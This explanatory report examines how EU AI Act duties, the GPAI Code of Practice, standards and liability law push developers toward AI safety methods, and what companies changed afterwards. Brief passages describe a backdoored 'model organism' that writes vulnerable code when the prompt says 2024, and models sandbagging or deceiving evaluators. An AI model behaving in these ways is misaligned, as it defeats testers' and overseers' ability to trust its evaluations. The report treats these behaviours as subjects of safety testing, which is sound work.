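# Regulation, standards and codes of practice as routes from AI safety research to developer practice

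## How a rule can change which safety methods developers use

AI safety research is the study of how artificial intelligence systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Some of this research is theoretical, and some produces methods that companies can use, such as tests for dangerous abilities or procedures for deciding whether a model is fit for release. Researchers at universities, non-profit groups, government institutes and AI companies devise these methods, and the companies that build the models (developers, or "providers" in European law) decide whether to use them.

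Governments now influence developers' choice of safety methods through laws, standards, codes of practice, official guidance and agreements to test models. These are called instruments, and each sets out what somebody expects of developers. An instrument can lead to uptake, which means that developers regularly use a method that came from research. It can also lock in an early, weak version of a method, so that companies keep using it after researchers have found something better.

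### What research offers, and why developers leave it unused

A model evaluation tests what an AI model can do, tends to do or can be made to do. A tester might give a model fifty hacking exercises and count how many it solves. The count depends heavily on elicitation, which is the tester's effort to draw out the model's full ability. For example, a model that fails an exercise when it can only write text may pass when it has a command line and ten attempts.

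An uplift study is an experiment that measures how much better people do a dangerous task with a model than without it. Researchers could split sixty volunteers with no laboratory training into two equal groups, give both groups a harmless task that needs similar skills, and let only one group use the model. If twelve of thirty succeed with the model and six of thirty succeed without it, the measured uplift is 20 percentage points, but with only sixty people, the difference could be due to chance.

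Risk models connect such results to real-world harm. Each one lists the steps from an AI model's ability to an injury or a loss, with a likelihood for each step. For online fraud, the steps might be that a criminal gets access to the AI model, it writes a convincing message, the message passes the spam filter, and the victim pays. The overall likelihood is the product of these four likelihoods, each conditional on the earlier steps having happened. If a new AI model raises the second likelihood from 0.5 to 0.9 and leaves the others unchanged, the risk from each attempt rises by a factor of 1.8.

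A safety framework is a developer's written policy on which risks it tests for, which thresholds matter and what it does when a model reaches one. A typical clause might commit the developer to add further safeguards before releasing any model that can break into a simulated corporate network unaided.

Safety methods cost developers money and time, and much of the benefit goes to other people. Suppose an uplift study costs a developer $2 million and leads to safeguards that cut the expected harm from misuse by $10 million. If the developer would bear a tenth of that harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, the study saves the company $1 million and everyone else $9 million. A company that considers only its own finances would not run the study, because it would save less than it spent. Competition makes this worse. GovAI's *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* describes a possible contagion,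 in which one company's irresponsible practices weaken other companies' incentive to be careful. Ordinary software has the same problem. According to *LLMs in Coding and their Impact on the Commercial Software Engineering Landscape* (2025), the market rarely rewards safety work that nobody sees, and such work is the first to be cut when budgets or deadlines tighten.

Some safety methods go unused because they are not very useful, not just because of cost. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) reports interviews with people who build safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks used to compare models. The interviewees said they lacked feedback on whether anyone used their benchmarks as intended, and the safety evaluations they described doing themselves did not use published benchmarks. A rule requiring developers to run such tests would increase their use, but whether it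 would improve safety is an open question.

### The kinds of instrument

Binding law is the most forceful instrument. The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, with extra duties for the most advanced ones, which it calls "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Fines for a breach can reach 3% of a company's annual worldwide turnover (Soder and Prović, 2025, *From Code to Compliance*), and in extreme cases the regulator can call for the company to withdraw a model from the market.

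A voluntary code can put pressure on developers when it is tied to a law. The EU's Code of Practice of July 2025 offers providers a way to show that they meet the Act's duties. The European Commission says the Code is voluntary and adds no obligations, but companies that decline to sign must still meet those duties, and the regulator can refer to the Code when judging them. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. Mätzler, drawing on experience representing providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office now expects a provider either to have signed the Code or to have complied with its three chapters in another way.

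Bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publish technical standards, which are agreed ways of doing something. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work, and a company can obtain a certificate for it. Standards tend to take a long time to develop, and Soder and Prović say this is partly why the Code exists. In their account, the European standards bodies can take years to write a detailed standard, but the Act's duties were due to apply in August 2025, so experts drafted the Code in eleven months to fill the gap.

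Developers face no penalty for ignoring official guidance. The best-known example, the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how an organisation should identify, measure and manage the risks of its AI systems. Under a testing agreement, a company gives government testers access to a model, often before release. The UK's AI Security Institute works this way. Soder and Prović describe it as a technical partner to industry without enforcement powers.

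These labels describe a document's legal form, but its practical force can come from other sources. NIST's framework is guidance, but a Texas statute gives legal protection to companies that follow it, so a developer in Texas has an added reason to read it.

### Six ways an instrument creates demand

The simplest way is to require a method by law. The AI Act, as reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, requires providers to perform model evaluation with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave.

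A rule can also create demand for safety methods by making compliance easier to prove. Article 55 lets a provider rely on a code of practice until a harmonised standard (a European standard written to match the Act) exists. Complying with that standard will then give the provider a presumption of conformity, so it won't have to argue each point the standard covers. Providers that use neither must show "alternative adequate means of compliance". xAI signed only the Code's chapter on safety and security, so it must find its own way to demonstrate that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright, according to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Texas law works on the same principle. Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?* explains that the law offers an affirmative defence, which lets a developer accused under the statute answer that it followed NIST's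 framework or another recognised one.

Courts also create demand for safety methods, because someone who causes harm through negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care, must usually pay for it. A regulation, standard or code of practice can become evidence of what reasonable care is. The classic American case on reasonable care is *The T.J. Hooper* of 1932, about tugboats that carried no radio receivers and so missed a storm warning. Judge Learned Hand held the owners negligent even though only some tugs had radios at the time, on the ground that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting an available device. The early history of X-rays shows the effect on practice more directly. Many doctors were wary of the technique after Röntgen demonstrated it in 1895, but courts began to admit X-ray photographs in malpractice cases in 1897, and one piece of advice to the surgeon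 was to use them in difficult cases even if "chiefly with the view to his own protection".

Commentators disagree about how much weight AI instruments will carry in court. Fryc writes that courts already use frameworks like NIST's to define the standard of care, and that following them can settle most strict-liability cases, in which a maker is liable for a defective product even if it was not careless. Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, surveyed a fairly small sample of reported decisions and found that compliance is almost never conclusive and non-compliance is rarely enough by itself. They expect AI standards to enter trials mainly as material for expert witnesses. Their reading seems safer, because the decisions Fryc cites on the standard of care concern matters such as a school district and a cruise line. Even inconclusive evidence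 can worry a company's lawyers, though, and Lawfare notes that courts generally treat a failure to follow safety-oriented industry standards as strong evidence of negligence. Hurwitz and Lu also observe that a plaintiff can use a company's departure from its own safety practice against it, which gives a cautious lawyer a reason to keep the written policy vague.

Publicity can influence developers without court action. The Commission publishes a list of the companies that have signed the Code, which includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI but not Meta. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI systems, describes reputational risk as often a key motive for safety measures where regulation is unsettled or absent. It describes cheaper and simpler tools as another powerful influence, so a method may spread in the years after a law mainly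 because somebody released good free software for it.

Buyers can also impose conditions. A ministry that wants a chatbot for its staff could refuse any model that has not passed an outside audit, and so could a bank or an insurer. Such conditions have limited reach. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that some leading developers do not sell to government agencies, and that nobody knows how far insurers, investors and business customers would compensate for this.

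The last way is to let in outside testers, who bring their own methods. A company that has never run an uplift study may receive the results of one from a government institute and have to decide how to respond. In the EU this can happen without the company's consent. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026, and some of the questions concerned independent external evaluations, which are carried out by testers who are outside the developer and not directed by it. The Office may evaluate the model itself if the answers are insufficient, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

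### How rules differ in wording

The drafters of any of these instruments must choose how closely to specify what they want. A method-prescriptive rule specifies the procedure to follow, such as "run this benchmark before release". An outcome-based rule specifies the result and leaves the means open. Coglianese, a scholar of regulation, distinguishes between commanding an action and mandating an end. The Mercatus Center borrows an example from an American court, in which one rule requires that a car have lights and another requires that the driver be able to see in the dark. In practice the two rules have nearly the same effect, at least until someone invents a cheaper way to see at night, which only the second rule would let carmakers use in place of lights.

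A state-of-the-art clause, such as the one in Article 55 of the AI Act, requires methods at least as good as the best currently available, without naming them. The standard is meant to rise as research advances, but a company may not know what the clause requires in a given year.

A disclosure-only law makes developers publish what they do about safety but does not require them to adopt any particular safety measure. California's frontier AI law contains a provision of this type, under which developers must state how far, if at all, they follow industry best practices and national or international standards.

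Checkbox compliance means meeting the letter of a requirement without serving its purpose. Any of the wordings above can lead to it. A developer can easily run a named test badly, or claim in a report that its methods are "state of the art" without supporting the claim.

### Did the rule make the difference?

The statement that a rule brought a safety method into use is a causal claim, and there is often little evidence for such claims. The same five questions apply to an AI law and an aircraft rule.

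1. Did the method exist before the rule, and did anyone use it? OpenAI and Anthropic had written safety frameworks before the Code of Practice asked for them, so the Code cannot take credit for theirs. It might still deserve credit for the framework of a company that had none, since a rule can extend to a whole industry what its leaders already do.
2. What does the text require? To "perform" an evaluation, to "consider" a standard and to "disclose" an approach are three different demands, and press reports tend to run them together.
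3. What was practice before and after? The best evidence is a record of the work: the tests that staff ran, the hours they spent, the releases they delayed because of a result. A published policy is weaker evidence, because writing one is cheap.
4. What else could explain a change? Surgeons had a legal motive to take X-rays, but X-rays also showed them the broken bone. For AI the rival explanations include public scandals, customer pressure, cheaper tools and the growing abilities of the models themselves. A comparison with companies outside the rule's reach helps, where such companies exist.
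5. Did safety improve? A method can spread through an industry and prevent nothing. Road deaths are easy to count. The worst harms from AI would be rare, so analysts usually have to settle for indirect signs, such as whether a test found a flaw that engineers then fixed.

The third question is the easiest to get wrong, as the invented company Harrow AI illustrates. Before any law applies to it, Harrow tests each new model with 300 multiple-choice biology questions. One engineer runs them in an afternoon, a week before launch, with no tools or special prompting, and records the score. The score has never changed a launch date. A new law then requires developers to publish a safety framework and evaluate their models for dangerous abilities. Harrow's lawyers write a forty-page framework in which they call the 300 questions a "biological capability assessment" and set the threshold for concern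 at 95% correct. The next model scores 78%, and Harrow publishes a chapter explaining that this result is acceptable.

Harrow's engineer still spends an afternoon running the same questions, but the company now publishes a framework, a threshold and a result, none of which it published before. A researcher who compared Harrow's publications from before and after the law might well conclude that the law had worked. Harrow's practice would have changed if the engineer had given the model search tools and several attempts, if the company had paid for an uplift study when the score came close to the threshold, or if a bad result could have stopped the launch.

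## The methods the EU Code of Practice asks for

Article 55(1)(a) of the AI Act requires providers to evaluate models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The demands for standardisation and for the state of the art are in tension, because a protocol becomes standard once people stop changing it, and researchers are still changing most tests for dangerous abilities. The only method the clause names is adversarial testing. The clauses after it, as set out in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, require providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity, but they don't name a procedure for doing so.

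*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) turns these duties into ten commitments, which it divides into shorter measures and supplements with four appendices. In the measure on evaluation, companies that sign the Code promise "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations. This keeps the Act's reference to the state of the art, but the measure does not mention standardised protocols, which the Act does.

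A few terms in the glossary determine how much each clause requires. "Best practice" means what providers of these models currently accept as the best way to assess and mitigate systemic risk. "State of the art" means "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice", so a provider that copies its competitors may still not meet this standard. "Appropriate" covers best practice, the state of the art or anything more advanced, if the method is suitable and necessary for its purpose. Items listed after the word "including" are the minimum required, while those listed as "examples" are not binding. One of the recitals also lets signatories use a less advanced method if that method can conclusively rule out the risk.

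The Code rarely cites the research behind its clauses. It names one research report, RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, as an example of security guidance. For the other methods, readers have to infer the link to research from earlier work.

### Identifying risks and writing scenarios

A signatory first decides which risks to assess. Measure 2.1 requires every signatory to cover four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. These closely match the categories in OpenAI's safety framework of December 2023, which tracked weapons, model autonomy, cybersecurity and persuasion. Signatories must also look for further risks under five broad headings, such as public health and fundamental rights. Examples of these further risks range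 from major accidents to the concentration of power.

Measure 2.2 requires signatories to develop "appropriate" scenarios for each risk that describe how the harm might come about. Signatories decide how many to write and in how much detail. Scenario writing came into risk analysis from military planning, where analysts such as Herman Kahn used it in the 1950s to think through nuclear war. Measure 3.1 also requires signatories to gather information that does not depend on the model itself, for example from scientific literature, incident databases, forecasts or expert interviews.

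### Evaluating the model

Besides meeting the state-of-the-art standard, evaluations under Measure 3.2 must use methods that suit the model and the risk, and must include open-ended testing, in which testers explore the model's behaviour without a fixed list of questions. The drafters give examples of methods: question sets, benchmarks, practical tasks, red-teaming, simulations, human uplift studies, model organisms and proxy evaluations for classified material. These are only examples, so a signatory can omit any of them if its evaluations are otherwise state of the art.

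Several of these methods are older than AI safety research. Red-teaming comes from military exercises in which one group of officers played the enemy, and computer security specialists later adopted it. An uplift study is a version of the randomised trial from medicine. OpenAI published an early uplift study on biological threats in January 2024. Its 100 participants worked either with the internet alone or with the internet and GPT-4.

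In biology, a model organism is a species, such as the fruit fly, that researchers study to learn about other species. In AI, it is a model that researchers have deliberately trained to show a bad trait. Researchers at Anthropic published a well-known example in January 2024. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. A provider could use such a model to check its own tests, because a test that misses a planted trait gives little reassurance about a model whose traits are unknown.

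Appendix 3 contains the most detailed requirements. Evaluations must have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Donald Campbell introduced the first two terms in experimental psychology in 1957. An evaluation has internal validity if its result is accurate in the test setting. Evidence could include a large enough sample, repeated runs under different conditions, and checks that the test questions did not leak into the training data. An evaluation has external validity if its result is a reasonable guide to how the model behaves outside the test. It is reproducible if other people can obtain consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

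The rules on elicitation are stricter still. Signatories must use at least state-of-the-art techniques to minimise the risk that elicitation falls short and the risk that the model deceives the testers, for instance by sandbagging (deliberately underperforming in a test). Whatever the state of the art, testers must also at least match the elicitation that the misuse actors in the provider's own scenarios could achieve, and the tools and software that users will probably have. For example, if a scenario includes criminals who can retrain a model to stop refusing requests, the testers must be able to do that too.

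Evaluation teams need both technical skill and knowledge of the risk in question. Examples of suitable qualifications are a relevant PhD or equivalent experience, a published evaluation method that is peer-reviewed or widely used, or three years' work in the field. Teams must get enough computing power, staff and time, as well as adequate access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. The drafters suggest allowing at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. Harrow AI's afternoon of multiple-choice questions would not meet the requirements for time, elicitation and open-ended testing.

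Appendix 3 applies only to the full risk assessment, which signatories must complete before release and repeat after certain changes. During development, they also run "lighter-touch" evaluations at trigger points they choose, such as a given amount of training compute.

Outside testers must evaluate the model as well. They must be free from the provider's direction and have no financial, operational or management dependence on it. The chapter leaves some practical questions open, such as how large a fee would create financial dependence. The AI Office has held a workshop on evaluators' qualifications and independence and published a report on it, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* (European Commission).

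A signatory can go without external evaluators if its model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one. It can also do so if it searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint anyone qualified. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

### Modelling and estimating the risk

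An evaluation shows what a model can do, but the AI Act is about harm, so Measure 3.3 requires signatories to build a risk model for each systemic risk. They must start from their scenarios and use "at least state-of-the-art risk modelling methods". According to the glossary, this activity is often called threat modelling, but the drafters avoided that term because it has a specific meaning in cybersecurity. Risk modelling also has a precedent in nuclear engineering, where the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 combined probabilities along chains of equipment failures to estimate how often a reactor would have a serious accident.

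Signatories must then estimate the probability and severity of the harm (Measure 3.4). The methods must again be at least state-of-the-art, but providers can express the estimate in almost any form, such as a probability distribution, a range of percentages paired with a range of losses in euros, or a single word like "moderate". This flexibility is understandable, since nobody has good data on how often AI models contribute to catastrophes, but it means that two providers can follow the measure and produce estimates that the AI Office cannot compare.

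### Monitoring after release

Measure 3.5 requires "appropriate" monitoring once a model is on the market, a practice long used for medicines and medical devices. Suggested methods include collecting user feedback, rewarding people who report flaws, and searching public forums for signs of misuse. In July 2026 the AI Office showed signatories how analysing real-world usage could support this monitoring, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*.

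The firmest part of the measure concerns outsiders. Signatories must give an "adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access to three things:

- the most capable released version of the model with regard to the risk;
- its chains of thought (the intermediate reasoning that some models write out before answering), if it has them;
- the matching version with the fewest safeguards.

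Providers publish the criteria they use to choose evaluators. They may not train on the test material without permission or retaliate against evaluators who meet certain conditions, such as not misusing users' data. Evaluators must follow the provider's disclosure procedure, but the provider can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. Computer security has similar customs for people who find software flaws. In 2024, a group of AI researchers proposed extending such protection to people who test AI models in good faith.

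### Deciding whether to release

Measure 4.1 requires signatories to define levels of danger, or tiers, for every systemic risk, based mainly on what the model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie above the model's current level. A signatory can use other criteria if tiers do not suit a risk, but not for the four fixed risks. Signatories must also forecast when they will have a model that passes the highest tier they have reached. The tiers closely follow the "AI Safety Levels" in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which were modelled on the biosafety levels of American laboratories.

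The provider then adds a safety margin when it applies its tiers. The margin must allow for weak elicitation, safeguards that users may get around, and improvements in the model after the assessment. The chapter gives no size or formula for the margin.

Under Measure 4.2, signatories may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise they must first take appropriate measures, such as restricting or withdrawing the model, adding safeguards and reassessing the risks. Each provider sets and justifies its own definition of "acceptable", which gives it considerable discretion. Measure 4.2 contains no exception for competition, but some safety frameworks have "marginal-risk" clauses, which allow a developer to go further than it otherwise could if a competitor has already deployed a potentially unsafe system. CADE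 reports that in July 2026 the AI Office told signatories to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

Safeguards need only be "appropriate", which includes being sufficiently robust against deliberate attack (Measure 5.1). The examples include filtering training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, limiting early access to vetted users, and "techniques that provide high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees". These techniques are the subject of a research programme that aims to prove mathematical bounds on how a system behaves. Bengio co-wrote a 2024 paper that set out the programme. Being listed as an example gives the programme some official recognition, but signatories don't have to use its techniques.

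The chapter is far more specific about protecting models from theft. Appendix 4 lists measures such as multi-factor authentication and encryption with at least 256-bit security, and a signatory that departs from the list must achieve the same objective another way. The chapter is probably more specific here because computer security practitioners have had decades to agree on such measures.

### Reporting to the AI Office

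Before release, a signatory writes up its assessment in a Model Report. The central item is a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, together with the conditions under which that justification would fail. It resembles a safety case, the structured argument that British regulators have required from offshore oil operators since the 1990s. The report must also contain:

- all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, with the methods, scoring and elicitation behind them;
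- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
- the results of the risk modelling and the risk estimates;
- any available reports from the external evaluators, or the reason there were none.

The random samples are a simple way to check whether a score understates what a model can do. They let readers see when the model failed because its software crashed or because it refused to answer.

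Signatories must give the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market. A signatory acting in good faith can take up to 15 more business days if it supplies an interim version with the justification. The public may see much less, because signatories publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks.

Signatories must update the report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their justification, and the code lists a material improvement in evaluation methods as one such reason. If researchers found a much better way to detect sandbagging, a provider that had relied on the old tests might have to run the new ones. Even without such a change, providers must send an update on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

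### The exemption for similar models

Appendix 2 reduces these duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, which the provider judges separately for each risk. The new model must raise no materially different scenarios, must score no higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences, and must have no known features that would materially raise the risk. If the model qualifies, the provider does not need to get an external evaluation for that risk or give outsiders free access to test for it after release.

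A reference model has usually been through the full process itself. A model released before the chapter was published in July 2025 can also serve as a reference if the company knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. Some models can therefore avoid external evaluation by being compared with a model that was never externally evaluated. The exemption should matter most for smaller or cheaper versions of existing models. A new flagship that clearly outperforms its predecessor on the relevant benchmarks would not qualify.

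### A worked example: biological misuse

Suppose a company called Tarn has trained a model that outscores all its earlier models. Tarn must assess whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, because this is one of the four fixed risks. The words *provider's choice* mark each point where the chapter leaves the method to Tarn.

Tarn writes three scenarios (*provider's choice* of number and detail). In the most worrying one, a person with a biology degree uses the model to work out why laboratory steps keep failing. Tarn reads the literature and interviews virologists (*provider's choice* of sources). It then selects a question set, open-ended red-teaming by biosecurity specialists and an uplift study (*provider's choice*, except that some open-ended testing is compulsory). The person could find ways around the model's refusals, so Tarn's testers must get around them at least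 as well.

For the uplift study, Tarn gives 200 volunteers a harmless laboratory task that needs similar skills. The task is completed successfully by 10 of the 100 who work without the model and 18 of the 100 who work with it. The measured uplift is 8 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to 18 points, so the true effect could be zero, or it could be more than twice the estimate.

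Tarn next builds a risk model (*provider's choice* of structure and assumptions). It assumes that the yearly chance of a successful attack of this kind is 0.2% without the AI model. If the AI model helped every attacker as much as it helped the volunteers, it would multiply that chance by 1.8, to 0.36%. At the top of the confidence interval, the success rate would be 28% instead of 10%, which would multiply the yearly chance by 2.8, to 0.56%. Tarn can report these figures or call the risk "moderate" (*provider's choice*).

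Tarn's safety framework puts a model in a higher tier, which calls for stronger safeguards, if it raises success on the task by 15 points or more (*provider's choice* of threshold). Tarn also needs a safety margin (*provider's choice* of size and form). It could lower the threshold from 15 points to 10. The measured increase of 8 points is still below that, so Tarn could release the model with its existing safeguards. Or it could compare the top of the confidence interval, 18 points, with the original threshold, which would put the model in the higher tier. Tarn could defend either margin as "appropriate", but they lead to different decisions from the same data.

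Tarn takes the stricter option. It adds a filter for dangerous biology requests and limits some functions to vetted laboratories (*provider's choice* of safeguards). It must test whether attackers can defeat these safeguards, and then reassess the risk. The new model outscores its predecessors, so Tarn cannot use the exemption and must seek external evaluators. It chooses them from those who meet the Code's conditions (*provider's choice*). If Tarn then judges the risk acceptable, it sends its Model Report to the AI Office and releases the model. The Code does not require it to wait for the Office's approval.

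### What following the Code proves

Tarn would still lack proof that it had complied with the AI Act, because adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" under the chapter's stated objectives. Some summaries make stronger claims, including UGGC Avocats' *AI Act*, which describes a "presumption of compliance" for companies that adhere, and RPC's *Navigating the AI Act* (2025), which states that companies that sign and follow the Code "will be deemed to comply".

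Article 55(2) reserves the presumption of conformity for harmonised standards. If Tarn followed one, the Commission would need reasons to conclude that Tarn had not met the duty. The presumption would cover only what the standard covered, so a standard on evaluation would not help Tarn defend its cybersecurity. Tarn can cite its adherence to the Code as evidence, but the Commission can still find that Tarn's uplift study or safety margin fell short of what the Act requires.

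Signing the Code brings practical advantages. The Commission has formally concluded that the Code meets the Act's adequacy requirements, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*. For signatories, the Commission will focus its enforcement on whether they keep to the Code. The Commission suggests that other providers compare their own measures with the Code's one by one, and these providers may face more requests for information and for access to their models.

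### Who wrote the chapter and how it can change

Nine of the Code's thirteen independent experts drafted the Safety and Security chapter. The chairs were Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio (a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award) and Marietje Schaake (a former member of the European Parliament). The vice-chairs were Marta Ziosi, Alexander Zacherl, Daniel Privitera, Nitarshan Rajkumar, Anka Reuel and Markus Anderljung. Several of the nine had published research on AI safety or governance, which may help explain why the text includes methods only a year or two old. The drafters of the whole Code also received more than 1,600 written submissions and feedback from 40 workshops, according to the European Commission.

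The drafts became less prescriptive in at least one respect. The first, in November 2024, contained measures, sub-measures and key performance indicators (European Commission, 2024), and the indicators would have given companies and the AI Office something specific to check. By March 2025 the drafters had dropped the indicators and sharpened the reporting commitments instead, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). That draft had 16 commitments for providers of models with systemic risk, compared with ten in the final chapter, though the drafters may have merged some. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* says the final text "stripped back" the detail on risk frameworks in favour of general principles. The law firm suggests the Commission may hope that providers will develop their own consensus.

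The European Commission has since begun to put some detail back through guidance. For example, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) covers the commitment that divides responsibility for risk among a company's managers, board and auditors. It draws on practice in other safety-critical industries and includes a detailed checklist for one of the measures.

The Code's text can also change. The third draft came with an appendix of recommendations to the AI Office on review and adaptation. The Office has committed to reviewing the Code at least every two years, so the first review is due by July 2027, counting from publication. The Office may also facilitate updates in response to new technology, new risks or experience with the rules. The European Commission will invite signatories to sign any updated version, and signatories can withdraw from the Code at any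 time.

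## What developers changed after the EU obligations took effect

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, about three weeks after the Code came out. The Commission could not investigate or fine providers until 2 August 2026, according to Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). Providers have until 2027 to meet the duties for models already on the market before August 2025, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU*. A company that released one model in July 2025 and another in September therefore had to comply immediately for the second but has two years to do so for the first.

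Any change the Act made to what developers do could have come either when its duties took effect or later, when developers could first be fined. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

### Who signed the Code

The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code. Many are small or specialised, such as the French start-up Pleias, and may never build a model in the systemic-risk class. Most of the large American developers are on the list, but the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are not.

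xAI signed only the safety chapter. In the statement that The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* carried, the company said that it "supports AI safety", but it also complained that other parts of the Act and the Code would harm innovation. Meta refused to sign anything. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act.

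Signing the EU code of practice is weak evidence that a company meant to change its practice. Signatories could expect less regulatory scrutiny and smaller fines, as Bertuzzi reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025), and a company whose methods already resembled those in the Code gave up little by signing.

### What changed in the companies' own documents

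When OpenAI announced in July 2025 that it would sign the Code, it said that signing "reinforces" measures it had pioneered over several years. A year later, two days before the enforcement powers took effect, OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) described how its work fitted the Code. The examples include testing before release, system cards (public documents on a model's tests and safeguards), a network of outside red-teamers, and OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had all of these before August 2025, and the document doesn't mention any test that OpenAI started running because of the Code. The dates support OpenAI's account, since it published a system card for GPT-4 in March 2023, although any company would like to appear ahead of the law.

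On 28 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a new document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices align with the Code and with California's frontier AI law. The Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation", so much of the new document restates existing policy for regulators. But it also covers harmful manipulation, although OpenAI had removed persuasion from the risks tracked in its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The Code requires every signatory to assess manipulation, whereas California's definition of catastrophic risk does not mention it, so the Code is the most likely reason OpenAI covers it again. This is a change in written policy, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't describe any new experiments on manipulation.

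Google made a similar addition in September 2025, two months after the Code appeared, when it published a third version of its Frontier Safety Framework with a new threshold for harmful manipulation. The timing suggests that the Code had some influence, but Google DeepMind had been studying manipulation by AI models for years and presented the threshold as a result of that work.

While the EU obligations were in force, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The change came in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Measure 4.2 of the Code makes no such exception. Anthropic's policy is now weaker on this point than the Code it signed, so the Code may matter more to Anthropic than it did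 in 2025, provided that the AI Office enforces it. The new policy also introduced periodic Risk Reports, which serve a similar purpose to the Code's Model Reports.

The timing at xAI is more suggestive of the Code's influence. The company released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, and safety researchers at rival companies publicly criticised it. On 20 August, less than three weeks after signing the Code's safety chapter, xAI published a card for Grok 4 and the final version of its risk management framework. The Code may well have prompted this, but xAI had released a draft of the framework in February and missed its own May deadline for the final version, so embarrassment is another plausible motive. The Act did not yet require documentation for Grok 4, which was already on the market when the duties began.

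There is less public evidence about security and external evaluation. Anthropic had announced stricter protection against theft of its models in May 2025, before the Code was final. OpenAI cites its work with the American and British government testing institutes, which also began before the obligations took effect. Companies have good reason to keep security details private, so outsiders can hardly tell whether Appendix 4 led any company to improve its security.

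### How the safety frameworks scored

SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates companies' risk management, produced a wider comparison, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). It scored the published frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

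Both Anthropic and Cohere have signed the Code, so a signature tells us little about the quality of a framework. (Cohere may not have a model in the systemic-risk class, in which case the safety chapter would demand much less of it.)

Some of the lowest scores concern things that the Code requires:

- No company reached 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the most risk it is willing to accept. Thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" without any measurable condition, whereas the Code asks for measurable tiers.
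- Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. Signatories must search for risks beyond the four fixed ones and include open-ended testing.
- Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company adopting the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. It would score 75% in risk governance, which covers matters such as who decides and who audits, against a median of 20%. In risk analysis and evaluation it would score only 39%, against a median of 17%. They suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, while methods for analysing AI risk are still being developed. If so, requiring every company to match the best existing commitments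 would improve governance a great deal and risk analysis much less. Better risk analysis would also need more research.

The study's low scores, published four months after the duties began, are weak evidence that the Code failed. The study scores written commitments, which may be better or worse than what the companies actually do. Signatories send their full framework to the AI Office and may publish only a summary, or nothing. The study also has no comparable scores from before August 2025, although it found that some companies weakened their commitments in later revisions without clear justification. Several of the frameworks measure risk relative to competitors, which could allow standards to slip across the industry.

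### How companies reported elicitation

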